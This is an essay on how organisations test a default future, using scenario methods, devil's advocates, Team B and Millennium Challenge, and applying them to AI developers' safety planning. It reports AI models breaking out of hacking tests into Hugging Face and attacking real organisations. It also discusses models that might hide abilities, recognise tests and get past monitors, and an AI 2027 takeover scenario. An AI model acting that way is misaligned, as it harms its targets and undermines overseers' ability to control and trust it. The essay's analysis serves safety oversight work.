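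Adding detail to a story makes it easier to imagine and less likely to come true. People often respond only to the first effect. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The first group's typical answer was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, although the second scenario includes the first and so cannot be more likely.

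Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected experts' political forecasts for two decades, found a related problem with scenario exercises. When he asked experts to consider detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, they gave so many scenarios a substantial chance that their probabilities added up to more than one (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005).

For example, a hypothetical planner might think there is a 20% chance that governments will force AI developers to slow down within five years, and so an 80% chance that they won't. A facilitator then divides these two outcomes into seven stories that don't overlap and together cover every possibility, and the planner judges how likely each one is separately.

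| Story | Planner's estimate |
|---|---|
| Forced slowdown after a cyberattack | 12% |
| Forced slowdown after a biological attack | 8% |
| Forced slowdown after mass unemployment | 7% |
| Forced slowdown under a treaty | 10% |
| No slowdown, because governments fear foreign rivals | 35% |
| No slowdown, because companies lobby against it | 28% |
| No slowdown, because voluntary promises seem to be enough | 22% |
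| **Total** | **122%** |

Each estimate looks reasonable by itself, but the four slowdown stories now add up to 37%, when the planner began with 20%. Scaling all seven estimates down to total 100% still leaves a forced slowdown at about 30%. The planner now considers a slowdown about one and a half times as likely as before, despite having learned nothing about governments.

Tetlock found that experts who drew on many different ideas were more prone to this error than those who saw the world through one big idea. He thought flexible thinkers were better at imagining how each scenario might happen. If so, scenario exercises may have the least effect on the people most attached to a default future, while making open-minded colleagues take too many possibilities seriously.

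The error can do some good by accident, since a team that has ignored a danger probably ought to raise its estimate. It is safer to estimate the probability of the broad outcome first, write the stories afterwards, and check that the probabilities of the parts still add up to that of the whole. Shell's three miracles had the opposite effect because the planners presented each detail as one more condition that had to hold, so more detail correctly made the expected future look less likely.

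### Assumption-based planning, step by step

The method James Dewar and his colleagues developed at RAND avoids some of these problems because it starts from a plan's assumptions and does not need a story. The last two of its five steps turn the diagnosis into a plan of action.

Suppose a developer sets a capability threshold for a dangerous ability and raises an alert when a model reaches half that level. The developer needs six months to build the stronger safeguards.

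1. **Find a load-bearing assumption.** The safeguards will be ready in time only if the ability takes at least six months to double.
2. **Judge how vulnerable the assumption is.** By METR's latest estimate, ability on software tasks already doubles in well under six months. Other abilities may grow more slowly, but something that has just happened in one field is clearly plausible in another.
3. **Choose a signpost.** Staff could agree to act if the measured doubling time falls below nine months. A signpost set at six months would be useless, because by then the plan would already have failed.
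4. **Take a shaping action**, which makes the assumption more likely to hold. The developer could limit how much more computing power it gives each new model.
5. **Take a hedging action**, which prepares for the assumption to fail. The developer could start building the safeguards now, before any alert.

Shaping and hedging are easy to confuse. If dinner is planned for the patio, putting up an awning is a shaping action because it helps the plan to eat outside succeed. Setting a second table indoors is a hedge in case the plan fails. Hedges are often harder to get approved because they cost money and look wasteful while the plan is working.

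A signpost also needs somebody to watch it and an action that follows, which OpenAI's alerts lacked before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Assumption-based planning can miss an assumption that nobody thinks to list, and scenarios may help with that. Shell's planners noticed how much the company relied on spare oil capacity when they tried to describe a world without any. Most of the evidence that RAND's method improves decisions comes from cases described by its developers, so it is no stronger than the evidence for scenarios. But the method is easier to check, because a year later anyone can see whether a signpost appeared and whether the organisation did what it had promised.

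### Scenarios and games about AI

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI takes over AI research. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses a model called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold without knowing whether the model shares its goals. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The story has two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and people lose control, and one in which it slows down.

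*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies and AI systems and decide what each would do next. It reached people in power, including JD Vance, the American vice-president, who said in May 2025 that he had read it. There is much less evidence about whether it changed anyone's plans.

In one documented case, writing a scenario changed the writers' own priorities. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, describes the group's work on a sequel about what the American government should do. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. While writing this part, they realised that neither country could check whether the other was keeping its word, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to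 develop it earlier in the story and moved the subject up their list of real-world priorities.

This is good evidence that writing a scenario can expose a gap in a plan. To find such gaps, the essay recommends asking what happens next and whether every actor in the story has done what best serves its interests. For example, many people propose making AI developers legally liable for harm, but the threat of a lawsuit does little to help in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain has to choose between using a model it can't trust and losing its lead. According to the essay, liability may still be valuable in other futures, such as one where the main danger is criminals misusing a model.

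The question about interests can be applied too strictly. It allows for people acting against their own interests, through ignorance for instance, as long as the scenario gives the reason. But an analyst who applied it strictly in September 1962 would have left out Soviet missiles in Cuba, because putting them there was a mistake. Tabletop exercises could reduce this problem, because real participants get angry, misread each other and take risks that a lone author would leave out. They could also make it worse if the participants all come from the same few organisations and play a foreign government as they imagine it.

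*Intelligence Rising* is a longer-running game in which teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions. They reported that races between teams tended to be destabilising, that international agreements often emerged but were fragile, and that cybersecurity was very important. They also thought the game gave players a better sense of how complicated AI governance is. These conclusions rest on what the facilitators remember and believe. The facilitators also helped design the game, so recurring patterns may come from its rules as much as from how people would behave.

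Governments and research institutes usually prefer sets of scenarios. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, offers five, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties to produce another five. It leaves out any action by the British government so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes. It also warns that the real future will contain elements of each scenario. Because more than one can partly come true, their probabilities need not add up to 100%.

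Both sets of scenarios could help officials find policies that work in several futures, but neither organisation has shown that its scenarios led anyone to drop a policy that worked in only one.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), explains how forecasts and scenarios could work together. The predicted date for AI to match people at most economically valuable work has moved much earlier in recent years. In one large survey of researchers, the middle estimate for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047. Because estimates are so unstable, the review advises decision-makers to use forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for instead of arguing about the exact date. Military planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on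 how likely it is.

They also propose signposts, which they call triggers. For example, governments should revise plans that assume slow progress if AI can complete software projects that last several weeks without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger may be close. METR estimated in November 2026 that the best public models could complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours about half the time. A two-week project takes a person about 80 hours. Reaching that length would take roughly 1.6 more doublings, or less than six months at METR's latest rate. The trigger may take longer to reach, because succeeding half the time is a lower standard than working reliably without help. Even so, a government that hasn't decided how to respond has little time left.

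### Can a scenario become the new default future?

Shell's scenario exercises were partly meant to change expectations. Wack wanted to replace managers' picture of the world, and in 1973 his team made the disruption its standard case. The new picture was better than the old one but had its own assumptions. In January 1976, Shell's planners still expected nuclear power to supply nearly half of electricity by 1990, though they included a case in which it fell short. Shell withdrew its support for nuclear power two years later.

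Managers can also turn a set of scenarios back into a single forecast. Shell often used three scenarios in the mid-1970s, and managers were tempted to take the middle one as the most likely. From 1989, Shell normally used two. Wilkinson and Kupers add that people cling to scenarios as they become familiar, so planners have to keep replacing them.

*AI 2027* runs the same risk. When it was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but thought it more likely than not that the events would come later. Many readers took the year in the title as their prediction. The AI Futures Project says that anchoring on one scenario is perhaps the biggest danger of its method, and recommends writing many scenarios with different starting points. It also points out that a story doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of. The two endings of *AI 2027* help only a little, because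 they share the same account of how quickly AI improves until late in the story, and a company that planned for both would still depend on that account.

A scenario could become a default future more easily inside an AI developer than inside a government. Many of the developer's staff already expect AI to automate research soon, so a vivid story of how it happens would reinforce that expectation. The story might also make some dangerous choices look inevitable. Staff who have read a convincing account of two companies racing each other may stop looking for ways to avoid a race.

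Even careful reviewers can have a default future of their own. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against anchoring on comfortable futures, but they largely assume that investment in AI and progress in its abilities will continue. They state this assumption openly and say they do not develop the alternative, a long stagnation, in detail. The assumption is sensible given recent evidence, but they acknowledge that a stagnation would make much of their subject less relevant.

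The three-miracles test offers some protection, because planners can apply it to a new scenario as easily as to an old forecast. A developer that has come to expect the future described in *AI 2027* could list what that future requires: AI that is good at choosing research problems as well as writing code, enough chips and electricity, and governments that do not step in. Some of these conditions may be very likely. Staff could then estimate the probability of each, multiply the estimates, and see how much of their confidence had come from the story.

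## Do red teams and devil's advocates overturn a shared belief?

In premortems and scenario exercises, the people who made a plan have to question it. An organisation can also give that job to someone else, who has less reason to defend the plan.

AI developers already employ many critics, known as red teams, but most of them attack models. They try to get a model to explain how to grow a pathogen or to write working malware, and engineers then fix the weaknesses the red teams find. A plan red team instead attacks a plan or a judgement, such as the decision to release the model. Suppose testers attack a new model inside a sandbox and report that it is good at hacking but below the highest threshold. A plan red team would ask why anyone thinks the sandbox will contain the model, who would notice if it didn't, and whether the threshold is in the right place.

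People who attack a model usually take the default future as given. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when the models broke into Hugging Face, and adding more hacking tasks would not have made the test safer. A startling result can lead staff to rethink a plan, but only a red team that attacks the plan itself challenges the default future directly.

### Experiments on assigned and sincere critics

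A devil's advocate is a person assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whatever their own opinion. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of experiments on the technique. In a typical experiment, students worked on a business problem with an expert's recommendation alone, with the recommendation and a critique of its assumptions, or with the recommendation and a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Schwenk found that the critique led to better decisions than the recommendation alone, while the rival plan had no clear advantage.

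This is good evidence that an assigned critic can be better than none. But the students had not written the recommendation and lost nothing by rejecting it. A manager who has spent a year on a plan would presumably be harder to persuade.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied whether it matters that a devil's advocate is only playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes the design of one experiment, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant learned that two other people also preferred a low award. A third person either agreed or argued for a high award. Participants who met this dissenter believed either that the opinion was sincere or that the experimenter had asked for it. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, and the dissenter's were the same whichever of these the participants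 believed.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. A sincere dissenter was better at getting participants to consider other views.

One possible explanation was that participants did not know what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. They told some participants that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, told others that the advocate disagreed with it, and told the rest nothing about the advocate's view. They also measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. A sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate. Even a critic who believes the argument may therefore lose influence if everyone knows that making it is the critic's job. In the Behavioral Scientist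 interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

People also have a sensible reason to give an assigned critic's warning less weight. Suppose again that there is a 2% chance in any week that an enemy is about to attack. A devil's advocate who has to object every week will warn of an attack whether or not one is coming, so his warning should leave the estimate at 2%. If an ordinary analyst raises the alarm in 30% of the weeks before an attack and only 3% of quiet weeks, her warning is ten times as likely before an attack as in a quiet week, and should raise the estimate to about 17%. The devil's advocate can still change minds by pointing to evidence that others have missed.

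Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and ideas, which may or may not lead to better decisions. In 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested decisions directly by asking 135 groups of three people to choose among four job candidates. They divided the facts so that nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed did significantly better, even when nobody initially preferred the right candidate. The disagreement seems to have helped by making people share and examine their facts. This is encouraging for organisations where different people hold different parts of the evidence, as they did at OpenAI before the break-in.

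Schulz-Hardt had also compared real and assigned dissent in a 2002 experiment in which 201 employees and managers worked on an investment case. People tend to look for information that supports a choice they have already made. A devil's advocate reduced this tendency somewhat, but group members who really disagreed reduced it more. Together, the experiments suggest that an assigned critic is usually worth having when no sincere one is available.

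### Can a formal method do the critic's job?

Intelligence services also use structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods meant to make analysts question their own conclusions. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. An analyst uses it as follows:

1. List every plausible hypothesis, such as "Egypt is holding an exercise" and "Egypt is about to attack".
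2. List the evidence, and draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence.
3. Mark whether each item is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis.
4. Set aside evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well. Troops near the border fit both an exercise and an attack, but the evacuation of the Soviet families did not.
5. Choose the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, ignoring how much supports it.
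6. Check whether the conclusion would change if an important item or assumption were wrong, and name future events that would count for or against it.

The fifth step is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what people already believe. A popular hypothesis can have a lot of supporting evidence that fits its rivals just as well.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half to take a half-day of training and then use the method, and let the other half use whatever approach they liked. Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language,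 were in each tribe.

| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability after all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

Nine of the 25 trained analysts correctly chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Random guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

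Part of the problem is that the method has no step for population shares. The 12 characteristics fitted the Acanda and the Conda almost equally well. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population, which measures this fit, gives 1.6 for the Acanda and about 1.5 for the Conda. The Conda were the better answer because there were six times as many of them. Only three trained analysts used the population shares, compared with 13 untrained ones.

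A method that ignores the starting probabilities might weaken belief in a default future, but it would also discard well-founded ones, as it did here.

The trained analysts did not follow the method closely. Only five relied solely on evidence against each hypothesis, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own tables. But 15 checked how their conclusion would change if their assumptions did, compared with one untrained analyst. That is encouraging for an organisation that wants to expose an assumption its plans depend on.

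The experiment also gave analysts all four hypotheses, so it could not show whether the method helps people think of one they have overlooked. Dhami and colleagues see no reason to expect the method to work better on messier, real problems. They may be right about weighing evidence, but listing hypotheses could be the most useful step when everyone takes one future for granted.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that analysts gave in the same kind of test. Those who used the method were slightly less accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaged them across analysts, but averaging can't remove a mistake that all the analysts share.

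In 2018 Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, David Mandel and Philip Tetlock argued that most structured techniques push analysts in one direction, for example away from overconfidence, without any measure of whether they have gone too far. An analyst who has heard many warnings about overconfidence may start to call everything "possible", which doesn't help a minister decide whether to mobilise. They also argued that splitting a problem into dozens of small judgements may add random error, because analysts make each judgement inconsistently. Dhami's results fit this, as only one trained analyst scored the evidence consistently.

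A pilot study for RAND offers some evidence on the other side. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) also complained that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation, but they found that reports using them covered a broader range of possible outcomes. This is closer to what a team with an unexamined default future needs than a small gain in accuracy would be. However, analysts may have chosen the techniques for questions that already seemed open, which could explain the difference.

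### Israel's "on the contrary" unit

After 1973, Israel's military intelligence branch set up a devil's advocate unit called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary". Kuperwasser, who had headed the branch's research division for several years, described the unit favourably in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers whom other analysts respected wrote papers opposing the prevailing assessments and sent them directly to the head of military intelligence and other decision-makers. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely.

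By October 2023 the unit was tiny. All Israel News reports in *IDF implements radical changes in its intelligence branch after Oct 7 failures* that it had two officers, who could challenge only the research division's assessments. Hanauer and Connell (2024) instead count one civilian employee and a few reservists in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*.

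The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head still warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He thought Hamas was alarmed because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the Palestinian Authority, its rival, was recovering. He made this case in papers on 21 and 26 September that went to army and government decision-makers. He also presented it at an annual intelligence meeting on 26 September and to the head of military intelligence the next day, ten days before Hamas attacked.

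This account comes from a letter the officer wrote in December 2023, when he had strong reason to stress his foresight. But he gave specific dates and said many people had received the papers, so others could easily have contradicted him if he had invented them.

Nobody seems to have acted on the warnings. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger staff would have helped, because senior officers were unwilling to believe anything that contradicted their view of Hamas. The first known request from a senior commander for a sceptical second look at the intelligence on Gaza came from the chief of staff, a few hours before the attack. The unit's head had in effect asked "what if we're wrong?" four times in a week, but DW reports that the army's inquiry found no discussion of that question.

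His argument also had a weakness, in that it relied on politics and predicted a "confrontation", which could have meant another round of rocket fire. At about the same time, a sergeant in signals intelligence emailed senior officers that Hamas fighters had practised the Jericho Wall plan and that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". The sergeant had better evidence about the kind of attack than the head of the unit did, but less access to the country's leaders. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone combined the two warnings. Hanauer and Connell suggest that a war game based on the captured plan could have tested whether the plan was really beyond Hamas's abilities.

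The officer's job probably also made his warning easier to dismiss. He appears to have believed what he wrote, but his readers knew his unit existed to disagree. Nobody has published a count of the unit's earlier false alarms, so it is hard to know how much attention this warning deserved.

Uri Bar-Joseph, a scholar of the 1973 war, told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people inside military intelligence gave warnings in 1973 and its head ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. If he is right, the unit was needed more in 2023 but had fewer allies.

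The army has since expanded the unit, extended its authority to all of military intelligence and raised its head to the rank of brigadier general. Milshtein (2025), in *The operation in Gaza required immediate foresight*, urged the unit to start at once by questioning the army's aims in Gaza and the idea that more force would win concessions. The higher rank should make the unit harder to overlook, but other generals can still ignore its papers.

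### Team B: critics who overshot

The Israeli critics were right, but their readers gave them too little attention. In the United States in 1976, a more influential group of critics replaced one questionable belief with another.

Two years earlier the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, Roberta's husband, had argued that American intelligence repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. The president's outside intelligence advisers wanted an independent check on official estimates. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed to let three groups of outsiders study the same secret evidence as the government's analysts. Two groups examined missile accuracy and air defences, and caused little controversy. The third examined Soviet aims and became famous as Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members already took a darker view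 of the Soviet Union than the CIA did.

Team B had most of the advantages that Israel's unit lacked. Its members were eminent, sincere and well informed, and the director of the CIA had invited their criticism. When they debated the government's analysts, many of whom were much younger, they won easily.

They accused the analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and so wanted weapons only to deter an attack. This was a good challenge, because the CIA had made a similar mistake about Khrushchev in 1962.

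But Team B's own view was also hard to disprove. Its members found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that it might have done so without the Americans noticing. By this reasoning, failing to find a weapon could never count as evidence that it did not exist. They also thought the Soviet air force might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that many.

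A Senate committee reviewed the exercise in 1978 and concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome. Pipes replied to such criticism that the team was meant to make the strongest case for a different reading of the evidence. A one-sided case can be useful if someone impartial hears both sides and decides between them, but nobody did that in this exercise. Team B's conclusions soon leaked to the press, and people who wanted higher military spending used them to argue for it.

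This outcome is compatible with Nemeth's finding that sincere dissent makes people think, because a sincere dissenter can still be wrong. Critics should therefore have to name signposts for their own beliefs too. Team B could have said how many bombers it expected by 1978, which would have provided an early test of its forecast.

### Millennium Challenge: a result set aside

A critic can also win without changing much. In July and August 2002, the American military held a war game called Millennium Challenge to test new ideas about winning wars through better information and faster decisions. It cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people, in the field and in computer simulations.

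Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, commanded the enemy forces of a fictional country in the Persian Gulf. He expected the Americans to intercept his radio messages, so he sent orders by motorcycle courier. He then struck first, with cruise missiles and a swarm of small boats, and the simulation recorded the loss of 16 American warships.

The organisers restored the ships and carried on. They also restricted what Van Riper could do. For example, he had to leave some of his anti-aircraft radars exposed and could not attack the aircraft that brought in American troops. He gave up command in protest, and the American side won.

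Restoring the ships was reasonable. Thousands of troops had come for exercises that depended on the fleet, and General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that ending the game on the first day would have wasted the remaining days. Defenders of the organisers also said that the simulation had placed the ships unrealistically close to shore and modelled their defences badly. If so, the number of ships sunk was a poor guide to losses in a real war.

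The later restrictions are harder to defend. The command that ran the exercise admitted in its report that it had constrained the enemy so much that the ending was scripted, so the victory could not show that the new ideas worked against a resourceful opponent. The organisers could have kept the training on schedule and rerun the opening battle separately, with the ships farther out and their defences corrected, to test whether Van Riper had exposed a real weakness. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it let the team responsible for a release decide which of its critics' objections were realistic.

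### What a critic needs

Five conditions seem to help a critic change a plan: sincere disagreement, independence, access to information, a reader with the power to act, and that reader's duty to reply. Only sincere disagreement has direct experimental support. Leaders can't order anyone to disagree sincerely, but they can look for people who already do. A developer could ask staff to estimate anonymously the chance that a model will escape during a test, then invite those with the highest estimates to make their case.

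The evidence that independence matters comes mainly from Team B and Millennium Challenge. Team B was independent of the CIA's analysts, but the way its members were chosen tied it to the opposite view. In Millennium Challenge, Van Riper was free to think as he liked, but his opponents' superiors controlled the rules. A red team that reviews a plan therefore needs members with varied opinions and a referee who has no stake in the result.

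Schulz-Hardt's experiment gives indirect evidence that access to information matters, because its groups could find the best candidate only by pooling what they knew. The Israeli case suggests that access matters for official critics too. Access and independence can conflict, because insiders know the most but depend on the people they criticise. One attempt to get both is to use embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

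The only support for giving dissenters a powerful reader comes from institutional examples, which also show that such a reader is not enough. The head of Israel's devil's advocate unit reached the most senior people in military intelligence, but they did not act. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poorly monitored tests reached senior executives, who replied that the tests had to move quickly.

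A duty to reply might have helped in both cases, but no experiment discussed here tested one. The closest evidence comes from research on accountability, which Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed in 1999. They found that people think more self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who have already committed themselves tend to defend their decision instead. This suggests leaders should have to answer a plan red team before they announce a release date.

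The reply should also address the objection. If OpenAI's executives had only been required to reply, they could have cited the schedule. Explaining why a poorly monitored test was safe, and what result would lead them to stop it, would have been harder.

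## How do AI developers test their expectations now, and what do outsiders add?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Less is public about how either company questions its own plans. The published documents cover emergency drills, searches for new kinds of danger, and written arguments that a model is safe.

### Drills and unknown dangers

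OpenAI made two unusual promises in the first draft of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It would keep searching for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified, and it would hold safety drills, ideally at least once a year, to practise for fast-moving emergencies. The drills would include the pressures of OpenAI's own business and culture, so it treated itself as a possible cause of failure.

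Neither promise appears in that form in version 2, from April 2025. Under version 2, OpenAI still has to search for risks broadly and add new categories. But it sets a threshold for a danger only if staff can measure the ability involved, and they probably can't do that for a danger that someone has just thought of. Losing the drills may have mattered more. On 27 June 2026, on-call staff had to decide whether an improvised message board was a reason to stop a test. A team that had rehearsed such an alert would probably have discovered that the company had no clear rule about who could stop a run.

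In October 2024, Anthropic promised similar exercises for incidents such as the theft of a model's weights or a pause in training after a model reached a threshold. The exercises can show whether staff can carry out a plan in an emergency the company expects, but not whether it expects the right emergencies.

Outsiders can be sure that a practice is missing only if the company or an investigator tells them. For example, OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor the cybersecurity tests that led to the July break-in. No developer seems to have published a premortem about its own safety plan, but a developer that ran one might well keep it private, as Miller and Rosenblum did with theirs. The same is true of scenario exercises.

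The closest thing to a documented plan red team is Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, which looks for ways the company's own safety methods could fail. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, an internal one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an external one by METR. The internal reviewers depended on their employer, but outsiders could read their objections.

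### An argument with its assumptions on show

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's regular Risk Report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In its section on misaligned models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that staff have thought of the dangers that matter.

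Anthropic also lists ways in which it could be wrong. Models might recognise tests more often than staff believe, and abilities or inclinations might change suddenly with scale, which would disrupt most of its safety plan. This list and the five assumptions from Google DeepMind's researchers are some of the best public evidence that developers examine their default futures. The report also includes a review by Claude. A model may spot errors in the reasoning, but its review is weak evidence about whether models like it are hiding something.

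A written argument like this is called a safety case, and a reason it might fail is called a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a checklist of defeaters for the claim that a model can't help much with cyberattacks. It recommends that outsiders help look for defeaters, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems.

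They also show how quickly small doubts add up. For a fragment of a safety case with seven parts, all of which had to hold, they found that one must be 99.3% sure of each part to be 95% sure of the whole, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If Anthropic's eight claims were independent, all had to hold, and each was 95% likely, the whole argument would have only a 66% chance of being sound.

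Anthropic's argument is sturdier than that, because some of its claims are about safeguards that would limit the harm if other claims proved false. But those safeguards provide less protection if one mistake can make several claims false at once. For example, a model that hid its abilities better than anyone expected might pass the tests and also get past the monitors.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to incidents in which its models had attacked real organisations during tests.

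Anthropic did not always treat the incidents as evidence about its models. In a letter to Congress, it blamed "misconfiguration" rather than misaligned goals, according to a list of complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic later backed away from this explanation and that Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better. A badly configured test may well have been part of the cause, but that explanation also allowed people to keep their existing belief, as the explanation that Egypt was holding a military exercise did in 1973.

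### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of these reports and has tended to accept Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined the February report's argument that models automating research posed very little risk of a catastrophe. Much of the evidence came from a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

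The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the August report's section on misaligned models. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions.

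Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to give the models good goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

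METR's reason for agreeing that the risk was low matters more than the agreement itself. Good safeguards might also keep a more capable model safe, but if the risk was low because the model's abilities were limited, each new model puts the conclusion in doubt. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so the company could keep reporting a low risk after it had risen.

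METR had much better access for its next reviews, which it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. But it thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research, which is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress.

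*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of the August report said about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

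The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny. In Anthropic's example, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain; a year at 1.97 times normal speed would bring about a 76-fold gain. Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell these apart, so a reader who learned only that the figure was below two would miss how close the company was to two.

The public can't check METR's reasoning either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, which is much better than silent censorship. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself found hard to interpret.

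### Evaluators who work inside

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. They also don't examine the company's own procedures, including whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from this argument. But the break-in supports Apollo's case, since an unreleased model caused most of the damage.

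METR tried an early version of this in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face four months after the exercise ended. Evaluators who visit a company for one month cannot check what it does with the models it trains afterwards, which is a good reason for them to stay there.

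In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they assess. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says the six METR staff can use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team.

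OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally).

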